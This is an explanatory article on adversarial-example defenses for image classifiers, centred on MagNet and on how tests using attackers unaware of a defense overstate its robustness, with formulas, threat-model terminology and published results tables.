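# Adversarial-example defenses tested only against attackers who do not know the defense exists

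## What does it mean for an attacker to be unaware of a defense?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. With image classifiers, the alteration is usually a faint pattern over the pixels, so a person still sees a dog but the network labels it a cat. Researchers have proposed many defenses. Some retrain the classifier. Others leave it unchanged and add a step before it, such as a filter meant to remove the pattern or a detector that rejects suspicious images.

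The reported robustness of many of these defenses comes from a test in which adversarial examples are made against the undefended classifier and then passed through the defense. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) uses this test on a system that combines a detector with a "reformer", a network that alters each image before classification to remove the perturbation. The attacker in such a test is *oblivious*, meaning they know the classifier but don't know that it is defended. An attacker who designs the attack after learning about the defense may do far better.

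### Adversarial examples and the usual ways of making them

For an input image $x$, a neural-network classifier computes one number per class, called a logit and written $Z(x)_i$ for class $i$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities, and the class with the highest probability is the network's answer. Given an image $x$ of true class $y$, the attacker looks for a nearby image $x'$ that the network puts in a different class. An *untargeted* attack succeeds with any wrong class, while a *targeted* attack must produce a class $t$ that the attacker chose beforehand. Targeted attacks succeed less often and need larger changes, according to the detector survey *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021). The choice therefore affects how hard a test is. Meng and Chen used untargeted attacks on MagNet, which they treated as the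 worse case for a defender. Carlini and Wagner (2017) used only targeted attacks in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, a study of ten detectors.

"Nearby" needs a measure, and nearly everyone uses an $L_p$ norm of the difference $\delta = x' - x$:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

$L_2$ is Euclidean distance, and $L_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes. $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel value, and $L_0$ is the number of pixels changed. On images with 256 brightness levels, an $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every pixel value by up to eight levels. These norms all stand in for human perception, and Meng and Chen remarked that nobody has settled which is best.

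Adversarial examples also carry over from one model to another, a tendency known as transfer. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that a relatively large fraction of the examples made on one network also fool networks with a different number of layers or different initial weights, and networks trained on a separate set of images. Transfer lets an attacker use examples made on a substitute to attack a network they cannot inspect. An oblivious attacker depends completely on transfer, because they make examples on the classifier alone, and those examples have to work on the classifier plus its defense.

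Most tests of these defenses draw on a few attack algorithms. The simplest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It computes the gradient of the training loss $J$ with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which each pixel would have to move to make the network more wrong, and then moves every pixel that way by the same amount $\epsilon$:

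$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. The attack requires a single gradient computation. In one of the paper's experiments, a network misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

The iterated form takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and, after each, clips the image back into the permitted region around $x$:

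$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{\epsilon,x}\big(x_k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x_k, y))\big)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts this procedure from a random point inside the region, often with several restarts. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) ran it from 100,000 random starting points per example. The final losses were close to one another, which suggested to the authors that a network that withstood PGD would withstand any attack that relies only on gradients.

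The Carlini-Wagner $L_2$ attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), turns the problem round. FGSM and PGD fix the distortion and push the loss up. This attack looks for the smallest distortion that does the job:

$$\text{minimize } \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(x'), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\big)$$

The squared distance keeps $x'$ close to the original, and $\ell$ moves it toward class $t$. The constant $c$ sets their relative weight. The attacker finds $c$ by binary search, because the label doesn't change if $c$ is too small, and the image moves too far from the original if $c$ is too large. Substituting $x' = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)$ and searching over $w$ keeps every pixel between 0 and 1.

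The parameter $\kappa$, called confidence, sets how far the logit of class $t$ must lead the others before a larger lead stops improving $\ell$. At $\kappa = 0$ the network only just classifies the image as $t$, while at $\kappa = 20$ the search continues until $t$ leads by 20. Examples with high $\kappa$ have more distortion and tend to transfer better. This makes $\kappa$ especially important in oblivious attacks, where the attacker cannot target the defense but can use a high $\kappa$ in the hope that the attack still works.

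### The distinction in symbols

Write $f$ for the target classifier, the undefended network, and $d$ for the defended system. If the defense is a filter $g$ in front of the classifier, then $d(x) = f(g(x))$. If it has a detector, $d$ may also return $\perp$, meaning "rejected". An attack succeeds when $d(x')$ is neither the true class $y$ nor $\perp$. Let $B$ be the set of all images within distortion $\epsilon$ of $x$, and let $L$ be a loss that grows as the answer gets more wrong. The oblivious attacker solves

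$$x_{\text{obl}} \in \arg\max_{x' \in B} L(f(x'), y)$$

and the evaluator then feeds $x_{\text{obl}}$ to $d$. Note that $d$ appears nowhere in the attacker's problem. The adaptive attacker solves

$$x_{\text{ad}} \in \arg\max_{x' \in B} L(d(x'), y)$$

Both of them search the same set $B$. So $x_{\text{obl}}$ is one of the candidates open to the adaptive attacker, and the best candidate cannot score lower than this one:

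$$L(d(x_{\text{ad}}), y) \;\geq\; L(d(x_{\text{obl}}), y)$$

Now let $L$ be 1 when the attack succeeds and 0 when it fails, and average over the test images. Robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that $d$ classifies correctly or rejects, is one minus that average. Hence

$$\text{RA}_{\text{adaptive}}(d,\epsilon) \;\leq\; \text{RA}_{\text{oblivious}}(d,\epsilon)$$

The argument holds for any defense, but it depends somewhat on the loss. With many classes, cross-entropy (the usual training loss) can be higher on an image the network classifies correctly, with its probability spread thinly over all the classes, than on one it narrowly misclassifies. Maximizing cross-entropy perfectly could therefore, in unusual cases, select the correctly classified image over the misclassified one. The untargeted Carlini-Wagner margin, $\max_{i \neq y} Z_i - Z_y$, avoids this because it is positive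 exactly when the network is wrong.

The inequality doesn't determine how large the gap is. If the defense does nothing, the two accuracies are equal. In the worst case, accuracy is near 100% against attackers unaware of the defense and zero against those who know about it. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, cite a measured gap for Qwen3-VL, a model that takes both images and text. JPEG compression of the input cut one attack's success rate from 93.3% to 21.6%, but the rate rose to 53.3% when the attackers optimized through the compression.

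Adaptive and oblivious tests also differ in who moves first. *CLIPure* (2025), following earlier work by Athalye and colleagues, defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defender has fully specified the defense, so the defender moves first. In an oblivious test, the attacker moves first by committing to a set of images before the defender introduces the defense. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, criticizes many papers for not stating who moves first, although a white-box scenario implies that the defender does.

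### Why a real adaptive attack can do worse

The inequality concerns the *best* adaptive attack, which nobody knows how to compute for a sizable neural network. Real attackers follow gradients and may get stuck at a local optimum. The accuracy that a defense keeps under an actual adaptive attack is therefore only an upper bound on its true robust accuracy, and Lin and colleagues label their own figures as upper bounds. A weak enough adaptive attack can even reduce accuracy less than an oblivious one does.

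For example, suppose the defense rounds each pixel value to one of eight levels before classification. The rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero, and PGD run naively through $d$ never moves from its starting point. The evaluator then records near-perfect robustness. But the oblivious attacker, who runs PGD on $f$, gets useful gradients and produces changes large enough that some survive the rounding.

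Other failures are harder to notice. Carlini and Wagner found that the choice of loss function was critical when attacking a detector and a classifier together, and that the most obvious loss often made a defense look much stronger than it was. One reason is that a single constant, $c$, must balance the loss against the distance term. If the loss varies over several orders of magnitude, no value of $c$ can do this, and the search fails even though adversarial examples exist.

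*CLIPure* reports a mistake in its own initial experiments. Its defense cleans an image by running several optimization steps before classification, and an attacker has to differentiate through those steps. The initial experiments used a default software setting that left out the second-order part of the gradient. The attack ran without an error message, but the incomplete gradient made the defense look stronger than it was. The paper points out that an attack using no gradients would have served as a check. Such an attack should not beat one with full access to the system, and when it does, the gradients are probably misleading. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports the same symptom in networks trained on FGSM examples, which held up better against white-box attacks than against black-box ones.

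An evaluator can start the adaptive search from the oblivious example and keep the better of the two, an easy safeguard that follows from the inequality. Lin and colleagues start their adaptive attack from the oblivious example, then run 60 iterations through the defense. They also check that accuracy does not rise when the attacker may change the image more, which could only happen if the search were failing.

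### Where the categories came from

Researchers were classifying attackers by what they know before anyone had added a separate defense to a neural network. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) lists what an attacker might have: training data, the way the system represents its inputs, the type of learning algorithm, the trained model itself, or feedback from it. Its experiments, which included the detection of malicious PDF files, use two scenarios built from this list. An attacker with *perfect knowledge* has the trained classifier. An attacker with *limited knowledge* knows the features and the type of classifier, collects similar data, trains a surrogate classifier on it, and attacks the surrogate.

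In both scenarios, the target was a single classifier and the attacker knew they were attacking it, so neither involves ignorance of a defense. In August 2017, *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* still described perfect and limited knowledge as the two settings that people typically consider.

Carlini and Wagner considered a classifier protected by a detector, and distinguished three adversaries by what they know about the detector. The perfect-knowledge adversary has the detector's parameters. The limited-knowledge adversary knows the type of detector and how it was trained, but doesn't have the trained detector or the exact training data. The third adversary generates examples on the unsecured classifier and "is not aware that the detector D is in place". The paper credits the three-way scheme to Biggio and colleagues, but their earlier paper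 has no counterpart to this third adversary. Carlini and Wagner called it the "Oblivious Adversary" in the first version of their paper and the "Zero-Knowledge Adversary" in the final version, which is why both names are still in use.

They wrote that any defense should trivially catch an attacker who does not know it exists. The test therefore serves as a screen that saves work, because by the same inequality a defense that fails it will also fail against better-informed attackers. For similar reasons, they used the limited-knowledge attack only when the oblivious attack had failed and the perfect-knowledge attack had succeeded. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, 2018) later explained that the category existed only to study an extremely weak attacker and to show that some defenses did not stop even that one.

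An attacker between the extremes knows the target classifier and the design of the defense but not the defense's trained parameters. "Grey-box" is the natural term for this attacker, and "white-box" for one who knows the classifier and the defense in full. But researchers have used both terms, as well as "black-box", for the oblivious attacker.

By the end of 2017, "zero-knowledge" was also used both for an attacker who had every parameter of the classifier and for one who had none. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of ten years of the field, used "zero-knowledge black-box" for an attacker who lacks exact knowledge of the classifier's features, learning algorithm, training data and parameters. The review adds that such an attacker always knows something, such as that an image classifier takes pixels as input.

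### One attacker under several names

Aldahdooh and colleagues resolve this confusion most clearly, by grading the attacker's knowledge of the classifier (white, black or gray box) separately from their knowledge of the detector (zero, limited or perfect). In their scheme, the oblivious attacker has white-box knowledge of the classifier and zero knowledge of the defense. Authors who use a single label for both may call this attacker white-box, black-box or gray-box.

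In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) call an attack white-box when the attacker makes the examples on the target model itself, or on a group of models that includes it. Their target model is Inception v3, a standard classifier, and their defense, HGD, is a network that removes noise from images before the classifier receives them. They made their "white-box" test images by running FGSM and its iterated form on Inception v3, alone or together with two other networks, but never on the denoiser. They acknowledge in a footnote that these attacks are oblivious in Carlini and Wagner's terms.

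Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, use the term "gray-box" for an adversary who has the model's architecture and parameters but is unaware of the defense strategy. They tested defenses such as JPEG compression and rebuilding the image from patches of clean photographs against this adversary. Zhang and Gao (2021), in *Countering Adversarial Examples*, define "gray-box" in almost the same words for a defense that combines compression with noisy training. Their attacker makes examples on the original network, but the defended system takes a vote among that network and four others, retrained on compressed images, that the attacker has not seen.

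*MagNet* defines a "blackbox" attacker as one who knows everything about the target classifier but not the parameters of the defense. Taken literally, this definition includes an attacker who knows that MagNet is running, but the attacks in the tests took no account of it. *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (Alam, Datta and colleagues, 2022) presents a defense that flags an image when two differently trained networks disagree about it. Alam, Datta and colleagues adopt Carlini and Wagner's zero-knowledge adversary but call it "black-box", and they note in a footnote that Carlini and Wagner did not use a "black-box" category.

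| Label | Used by | What the attacker has | What a reader can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "blackbox" | Meng and Chen | The target classifier in full; in the tests, nothing aimed at the defense | The attacker has the classifier's gradients, which "blackbox" normally rules out. The label also blurs not having the defense's parameters with not knowing of the defense. |
| "black-box" | Alam and colleagues | The unprotected network; no awareness of the second network | The attacker can inspect one of the two networks completely. |
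| "gray-box" | Guo and colleagues | The classifier's architecture and parameters; no awareness of the defense | "Gray" sounds like partial knowledge of the defense. There is none. |
| "gray-box" | Zhang and Gao | The original network; no awareness of the defense | The same, and most of the networks that vote on the answer are new to the attacker. |
| "white-box" | Liao and colleagues | The classifier behind the denoiser; the denoiser plays no part in the attack | "White-box" sounds like the strongest possible attacker. This one never optimizes against the defended system. |

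The "white-box" label is the most misleading of these because it makes the weakest test look like the strongest. A reader who skips the footnote in the HGD paper will conclude that the denoiser withstood an attacker with full knowledge of it. "Blackbox" understates how much the attacker knows about the classifier, but it can also overstate the result by suggesting that the defense would hold against anyone who lacks its parameters, including attackers who know it is there and train a copy to practice on. Athalye and Carlini note that the black-box threat model allows the attacker to know that a defense is in place and keeps only the exact parameters private.

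Usage has not settled since. *VideoPure* (2025) and *PurSAMERE* (2026), both on defenses that clean inputs before classification, call the oblivious attacker "gray-box", though *VideoPure* notes that the same attack counts as white-box when there is no defense. Lin and colleagues use "grey-box (purifier-unaware)", which specifies what the attacker does not know about. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attackers who collude against machine-learning systems, objects to the word "adaptive". Security researchers assume by default that an attacker knows about the defenses, so *SoK* argues that such an attacker needs no special adjective and that one without this knowledge should be called "naïve".

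The term with the worst conflict in definitions is probably "gray-box". *Keep It Real* (2025), which covers defenses that compress images, calls an attacker who does not know that the defense exists "black-box", even if that attacker has the classifier's gradients. Its "gray-box" attacker knows about the defense and can run images through it, but cannot compute gradients through it. A "gray-box" accuracy from *Keep It Real* therefore measures resistance to an attacker who knows about the defense, while one from *PurSAMERE* measures resistance to an attacker who does not.

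## How does MagNet work, and what did its authors report?

MagNet places its detector and reformer in front of an already trained classifier. Meng and Chen wanted the defense to leave that classifier unchanged, so that an operator could add it to an existing system. They also wanted the defense to learn only from normal images, so that nobody would have to predict the attacks. Earlier detectors had learned from examples of a particular attack, which Meng and Chen considered a basic weakness. One such detector flagged many normal images when trained on slight perturbations, and missed slight perturbations when trained on large ones.

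### Where adversarial examples are supposed to lie

A picture of 28 by 28 grey pixels is a point in a space of 784 dimensions, one for each pixel, and almost every point in that space looks like static. Pictures of handwritten digits differ in far fewer ways, such as slant, stroke width and the size of a loop. According to the *manifold hypothesis*, such pictures lie on a curved surface, a manifold, that has far fewer dimensions than the full space. Meng and Chen assume that normal examples lie on the manifold and adversarial examples lie off it. This is partly true by definition, because they call a misclassified image adversarial only if it does not occur naturally.

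They then name two causes of misclassification. An adversarial example may lie far from the manifold, where the classifier has learned nothing but must still output a class, or it may lie close to the manifold, where the classifier generalizes poorly. MagNet's detector rejects the distant images, and its reformer moves the nearby ones back toward the manifold. The name comes from the way a magnet pulls in nearby iron particles and leaves distant ones where they are.

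### The detectors

Nobody can write down the manifold of digits or of photographs, so MagNet approximates it with autoencoders. An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns the image into an internal representation, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from that representation. Meng and Chen train it on normal images to make the output as close to the input as possible. It should then reproduce new normal images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the reconstruction error

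$$E(x) = \|x - ae(x)\|_p$$

serves as an estimate of the distance from $x$ to the manifold. With $p=2$, the error is more sensitive to a large change in a single pixel, while $p=1$ gives more weight to small changes spread over many pixels. Meng and Chen found that one detector of each type was enough to cover both.

The detector rejects $x$ when $E(x)$ exceeds a threshold. To set it, the defender decides what share of normal images the system may reject, runs the detector on a validation set of normal images, and takes the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms within that share. (The paper has "highest", which must be a slip, because raising the threshold can only reduce false alarms.) On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Meng and Chen allowed each detector to reject at most 0.1% of 5,000 validation images, or five images. The defender needs no adversarial examples at any point.

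Some adversarial examples have a small reconstruction error and slip under this threshold. Meng and Chen noticed that the classifier often gives quite different answers on such an image and on its reconstruction, so they built another detector that compares the two. Let $P = f(x)$ be the classifier's probabilities for the image and $Q = f(ae(x))$ its probabilities for the reconstruction. The detector computes the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

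$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P(i)\log\frac{P(i)}{M(i)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q(i)\log\frac{Q(i)}{M(i)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

It rejects the image if the divergence is above a threshold, which the defender again sets from a false-positive rate.

This runs into a numerical problem when the classifier is very sure of itself. Softmax then gives almost all the probability to one class, often the same class for the image and its reconstruction, and the divergence comes out near zero even if the logits have changed a lot. Meng and Chen's remedy is to divide every logit by a *temperature* $T > 1$ before applying softmax:

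$$\mathrm{softmax}(Z)_i = \frac{\exp(Z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(Z_j/T)}$$

If a two-class classifier's winning logit leads by 20 on the image and by 12 on the reconstruction, then at $T=1$ the winning class gets more than 99.999% of the probability both times, and the divergence is about 0.000002. At $T=10$ the leads shrink to 2 and 1.2, the winning class gets 88% and 77%, and the divergence is about 0.011. A lower temperature worked better on low-confidence attacks and a higher one on high-confidence attacks. So on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, Meng and Chen used one detector with $T=10$ and another with $T=40$.

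### The reformer

An ideal reformer would not change the classifier's answers on normal images, and would turn adversarial images into something close to normal ones. MagNet uses an autoencoder as the reformer, $r(x) = ae(x)$, and the classifier labels its output. The autoencoder has learned what normal images look like, so its output should be closer to the manifold of normal images than its input was. Meng and Chen also considered adding random noise, but noise disturbs normal and adversarial images indiscriminately. The classifier is not trained on reformed images.

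Meng and Chen show some digits before and after reforming. The attacker's perturbation has no obvious pattern, but the differences that remain after reforming follow the strokes of the digit. So the autoencoder redraws the digit, with small errors of its own, rather than exactly subtracting the perturbation.

The networks are tiny, with three filters in most layers. The CIFAR-10 network never shrinks the image, so its hidden layers hold as many numbers as the input, and it could copy almost everything, including the perturbation. Meng and Chen trained it on images with added Gaussian noise, which pushes it toward removing small disturbances. They made sure that the networks worked but did not try to optimize them.

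### One image through the pipeline

Suppose an attacker has altered a CIFAR-10 photograph of a cat so that the undefended classifier labels it "dog". The attacker submits it to the defended system, which does the following:

1. An autoencoder rebuilds the photograph. MagNet adds up the absolute pixel differences between the photograph and the reconstruction, and rejects the photograph if the total is above the threshold.
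2. The classifier runs on the photograph and on the reconstruction. MagNet compares the two answers at $T=10$ and again at $T=40$, and rejects the photograph if either divergence is too large.
3. If all three detectors accept the photograph, the reformer rebuilds it and the classifier labels the rebuilt version.

Step 2 may well reject a photograph that the reformer would have repaired, because a successful repair changes the classifier's answer, which raises the divergence. This doesn't lower MagNet's score in the tests, because rejecting an attacked image counts as much as labeling it "cat".

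A rejected normal image counts as an error, so a detector can't look perfect by rejecting everything. MagNet lowered accuracy on normal images from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST, which Meng and Chen called negligible, and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10, which they called small. The CIFAR-10 drop means about 40% more errors. On that dataset, Meng and Chen had capped false alarms at 0.5% for the reconstruction-error detector and 1% for each of the two divergence-based detectors. Rejections can therefore account for up to about 2.5 of the 3.8 lost points. The reformer probably caused most of the rest by blurring images that the classifier used to get right.

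### Results against attackers who ignored MagNet

In the main experiment, Meng and Chen ran ten oblivious attacks on each dataset, using FGSM, its iterated form, three versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack, and DeepFool. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear near the current image, takes a small step toward the closest decision boundary, and repeats until the image crosses one. The table shows accuracy on the attacked images, with rejections counted as correct in the MagNet columns.

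| Attack | MNIST limit | MNIST, undefended | MNIST, with MagNet | CIFAR-10 limit | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, with MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, $L_\infty$ | 0.005 | 96.8% | 100.0% | 0.025 | 46.0% | 99.9% |
| FGSM, $L_\infty$ | 0.010 | 91.1% | 100.0% | 0.050 | 40.5% | 100.0% |
| Iterated, $L_\infty$ | 0.005 | 95.2% | 100.0% | 0.010 | 28.6% | 96.0% |
| Iterated, $L_\infty$ | 0.010 | 72.0% | 100.0% | 0.025 | 11.1% | 99.9% |
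| Iterated, $L_2$ | 0.5 | 86.7% | 99.2% | 0.25 | 18.4% | 76.3% |
| Iterated, $L_2$ | 1.0 | 76.6% | 100.0% | 0.50 | 6.6% | 83.3% |
| DeepFool, $L_\infty$ | none | 19.1% | 99.4% | none | 4.5% | 93.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner, $L_2$ | none | 0.0% | 99.5% | none | 0.0% | 93.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner, $L_\infty$ | none | 0.0% | 99.8% | none | 0.0% | 83.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner, $L_0$ | none | 0.0% | 92.0% | none | 0.0% | 77.5% |

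MagNet's most impressive results were against the Carlini-Wagner $L_2$ attack, where it raised robust accuracy from zero to 99.5% on MNIST and 93.7% on CIFAR-10. Meng and Chen believed MagNet was the first effective defense against this attack. Its weakest results were 92.0% on MNIST, against the $L_0$ version, and 76.3% on CIFAR-10, against the iterated $L_2$ attack. Aldahdooh and colleagues suggest that $L_0$ attacks are difficult for defenses of this type because the attacks change only a few pixels, which a denoiser may leave unchanged.

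Six of the ten MNIST rows provide little evidence about MagNet, because the undefended classifier was still at least 72% accurate. At a limit of 0.005, FGSM can move a pixel by just over one brightness level out of 255, and the undefended classifier still got about 97% of the images right. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), which describes a defense that compares the classifier's answers before and after simplifying an image, gives 0.3 as the limit that many papers consider reasonable on MNIST. That is 30 to 60 times what Meng and Chen allowed. Even at about 0.125, FGSM left the undefended MNIST classifier of Aldahdooh and colleagues 77% accurate. These results don't imply that MagNet would have failed against stronger FGSM. Aldahdooh and colleagues rebuilt its detectors and found that they caught every successful FGSM example at 0.125 and above.

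The CIFAR-10 attacks substantially reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy, so those results are a better test of MagNet. Robust accuracy against FGSM is 99.9% or 100.0%, compared with the same system's 86.8% on clean photographs. The classifier can hardly be more accurate on attacked photographs than on clean ones, so MagNet must have rejected many of the attacked ones. Meng and Chen label the column "classification accuracy", which could easily mislead a reader who has skipped the definition.

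When Meng and Chen doubled the distortion limit for the iterated $L_2$ attack on CIFAR-10 from 0.25 to 0.50, robust accuracy rose from 76.3% to 83.3%. An attacker with the larger limit could still have submitted the less distorted images, so the true robust accuracy at 0.50 cannot exceed 76.3%. Measured accuracy rose because the attack used the extra distortion to fool the classifier more thoroughly, which made the images easier for MagNet to detect.

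### The dip in the middle of the confidence range

The same effect appears more clearly in a separate experiment on the confidence setting $\kappa$ of the Carlini-Wagner $L_2$ attack. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the share of examples that transferred to another network rose steadily between $\kappa=0$ and $\kappa=20$, then levelled off near 100%. Meng and Chen tried values from 0 to 40 on MNIST and from 0 to 100 on CIFAR-10. The attack succeeded almost every time without MagNet, but with MagNet robust accuracy stayed above 99% on MNIST and above 80% on CIFAR-10 at every setting.

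They also plotted the detector and the reformer separately. On CIFAR-10, the detector improves as $\kappa$ increases, while the reformer gets worse. A low-confidence example has only just crossed into the wrong class and lies close to the manifold, so a small correction from the reformer brings it back. As $\kappa$ increases, the example moves deeper into the wrong class and the reformer fails more often, but the distortion also increases and the detectors begin to reject the image. Meng and Chen (2017) therefore describe the two parts as complementary in the slides for their conference talk, *A Two-Pronged Defense against Adversarial Examples*.

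In the middle of the range, the combined curve dips because the reformer has already weakened and the detectors do not yet catch enough. Meng and Chen called this a window of opportunity for the attacker. They expected the same dip on MNIST but did not see one, and supposed that the classifier and MagNet were strong enough on that dataset to prevent it. In *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) found a dip on MNIST at $\kappa$ between 10 and 20. They had trained that MagNet themselves, and it did not match the published results.

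Other researchers tested the detectors alone, against attackers who took no account of MagNet, and their results fit this explanation. On MNIST, Aldahdooh and colleagues ran PGD with a limit on the $L_2$ distortion. The detectors caught 11% of successful adversarial examples at a limit of 1, 61% at 1.5 and 93% at 2, so without a reformer most of the smaller perturbations would have got through. *Feature Squeezing* reports that detectors rebuilt from Meng and Chen's description caught 96% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST but only 50% on CIFAR-10.

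On CIFAR-10, Aldahdooh and colleagues' detectors, which used only reconstruction error, caught 3% of successful FGSM examples at a perturbation limit of about 0.063, whereas Meng and Chen reported a score of 100.0% for their complete system at 0.050. The divergence-based detectors and the reformer may therefore account for nearly all of the original result, although differences in training could also explain part of the gap. This is hard to check because Meng and Chen's demo code covers only the Carlini-Wagner $L_2$ attack and does not include the attack itself. Carlini and Wagner, who broke MagNet within months in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017), found no CIFAR-10 defense in the released code and had to write their own from Meng and Chen's paper.

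### Would the results carry over to other attacks?

Meng and Chen conjectured that MagNet's results would carry over to other attacks, since they had not trained it on the Carlini-Wagner attack or any other. This is a reasonable argument against the worry that a detector has merely memorized the traces of the attacks in its training data. But it doesn't address the fact that all ten attacks searched for images that fool the bare classifier, and none was designed to keep the reconstruction error low or to survive the reformer. The conjecture proved too optimistic even for oblivious attackers, since Lu and colleagues later got most of their examples past MagNet by including the $L_1$ norm in the attack's measure of distortion.

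Meng and Chen also wanted a fair test to be independent of any particular attack, so they suggested comparing defenses on images with random perturbations below some distance limit. They conceded that a competent classifier would get most of these images right, so the test would need a great many of them. It also wouldn't measure security, because an attacker looks for the rare image that the classifier gets wrong.

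Meng and Chen were more cautious about why MagNet had worked. The design assumes that one function can measure how far an image is from the manifold, and that another can move the image closer without visibly changing it. They took their high accuracy as evidence that both assumptions were probably correct. But they wrote that, without a stronger justification or a proof, they could not rule out that the results were good because "the state-of-the-art attacks are not powerful enough". The slides list the assumptions as limitations and call them likely correct, but omit the warning about weak attacks.

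## Why did MagNet's authors argue for a grey-box attacker, and did they test one?

In MagNet's main experiment, the attacker took no account of the defense. At the other extreme is an attacker who knows everything about it, and Meng and Chen thought that trying to stop this one was close to hopeless. They argued for an attacker in between. Their paper defines three attackers, all of whom know the target classifier completely, including its structure, parameters and training procedure:

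- A *blackbox* attacker does not know the parameters of the defense.
- A *whitebox* attacker knows the parameters of the defense.
- A *graybox* attacker knows everything about the defense except its parameters. This includes its structure, hyper-parameters, training set and number of training epochs.

Training a network twice from different random starting values usually gives different parameters, so a grey-box attacker can repeat the defender's training procedure exactly and still not have the defender's autoencoders. In the paper, these trained autoencoders are secret. The slides for Meng and Chen's conference talk describe the attacker slightly differently, as someone who knows the possible defenses, including their trained autoencoders, but not which one will be running.

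### The argument against white-box defense

Laid out in steps, the argument in the paper runs as follows:

1. Adding MagNet to a classifier produces a new classifier, which consists of the detectors, the reformer and the original network.
2. A white-box attacker knows every parameter of the new classifier, so they can attack it with the methods that worked on the old one.
3. Any imperfect classifier has adversarial examples, and there is no sign that anyone will build a perfect one soon.
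4. The white-box attacker will therefore find adversarial examples for the defended classifier.
5. A defender could make the search difficult by hiding the defense or its parameters, but the white-box setting rules this out.
6. The defender should therefore assume a weaker attacker and keep a random choice secret, as the user of a cipher does with a key.

One slide states that "Whitebox defense is not practical" and that it would require the defender to either make adversarial examples impossible to find or build a perfect classifier. Meng and Chen also found that when they ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on their own reformer, all the resulting images fooled it.

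The argument is weak where it moves from step 3 to step 4. Step 3 is the claim that adversarial examples exist somewhere, but an attacker who wants a particular photograph of a cat labeled "dog" needs one close to that photograph. The paper's definition of an adversarial example has no distance limit, so even a picture of static qualifies if a digit classifier labels it a 7. Step 3 is almost certainly true under this definition, but it is very weak evidence of how easily an attacker can change the label of a given image.

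A linear classifier shows the difference. It assigns one of two classies according to the sign of $w \cdot x + b$, so every image has misclassified neighbors, the nearest at a distance of $|w \cdot x + b| / \|w\|_2$. An attacker with an $L_2$ limit of 0.25 fails on every correctly classified image for which this distance is above 0.25, even if they know $w$ and $b$ exactly.

Robust accuracy at a stated distortion is what matters. For an imperfect classifier, it can be anywhere from zero to the classifier's ordinary accuracy, and steps 1 to 3 do not determine where.

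Meng and Chen considered a third possibility, a classifier whose adversarial examples are hard to find even for someone with all its parameters. Their only example was defensive distillation, a training method that hides the gradients attackers follow, and Carlini and Wagner had already broken it. Meng and Chen wrote that they did not know how to find such classifiers "or even if they exist". That was reasonable in May 2017, when MagNet first appeared, but it left open a question that the slide's wording treats as settled.

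### What defenders have achieved against white-box attackers

One answer arrived about a month later, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Its method, adversarial training, runs an attack on the network during training and teaches the network to classify the results correctly:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

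The defender keeps nothing secret. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, tests them with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. If another attack reduces a classifier's accuracy further, RobustBench lists the lower figure. The table below compares its CIFAR-10 results with two results that are backed by a proof.

| CIFAR-10 classifier | Distortion limit | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Evidence |
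|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, on RobustBench | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 94.8% | 0.0% | Attacks |
| Adversarial training, 2017 | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 87.1% | 44.0% | Attacks |
| Adversarial training, best on RobustBench | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% | Attacks |
| *LipNeXt* | $L_2$, 0.28 | 92.7% | 68.6% | Proof |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | $L_2$, 0.5 | 75.2% | 62.8% | Proof, with a small chance of error |

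The first three robust accuracies are only upper bounds. One network on the leaderboard scored 71.3% under AutoAttack, and adding examples transferred from the network it was based on lowered that to 64.2%.

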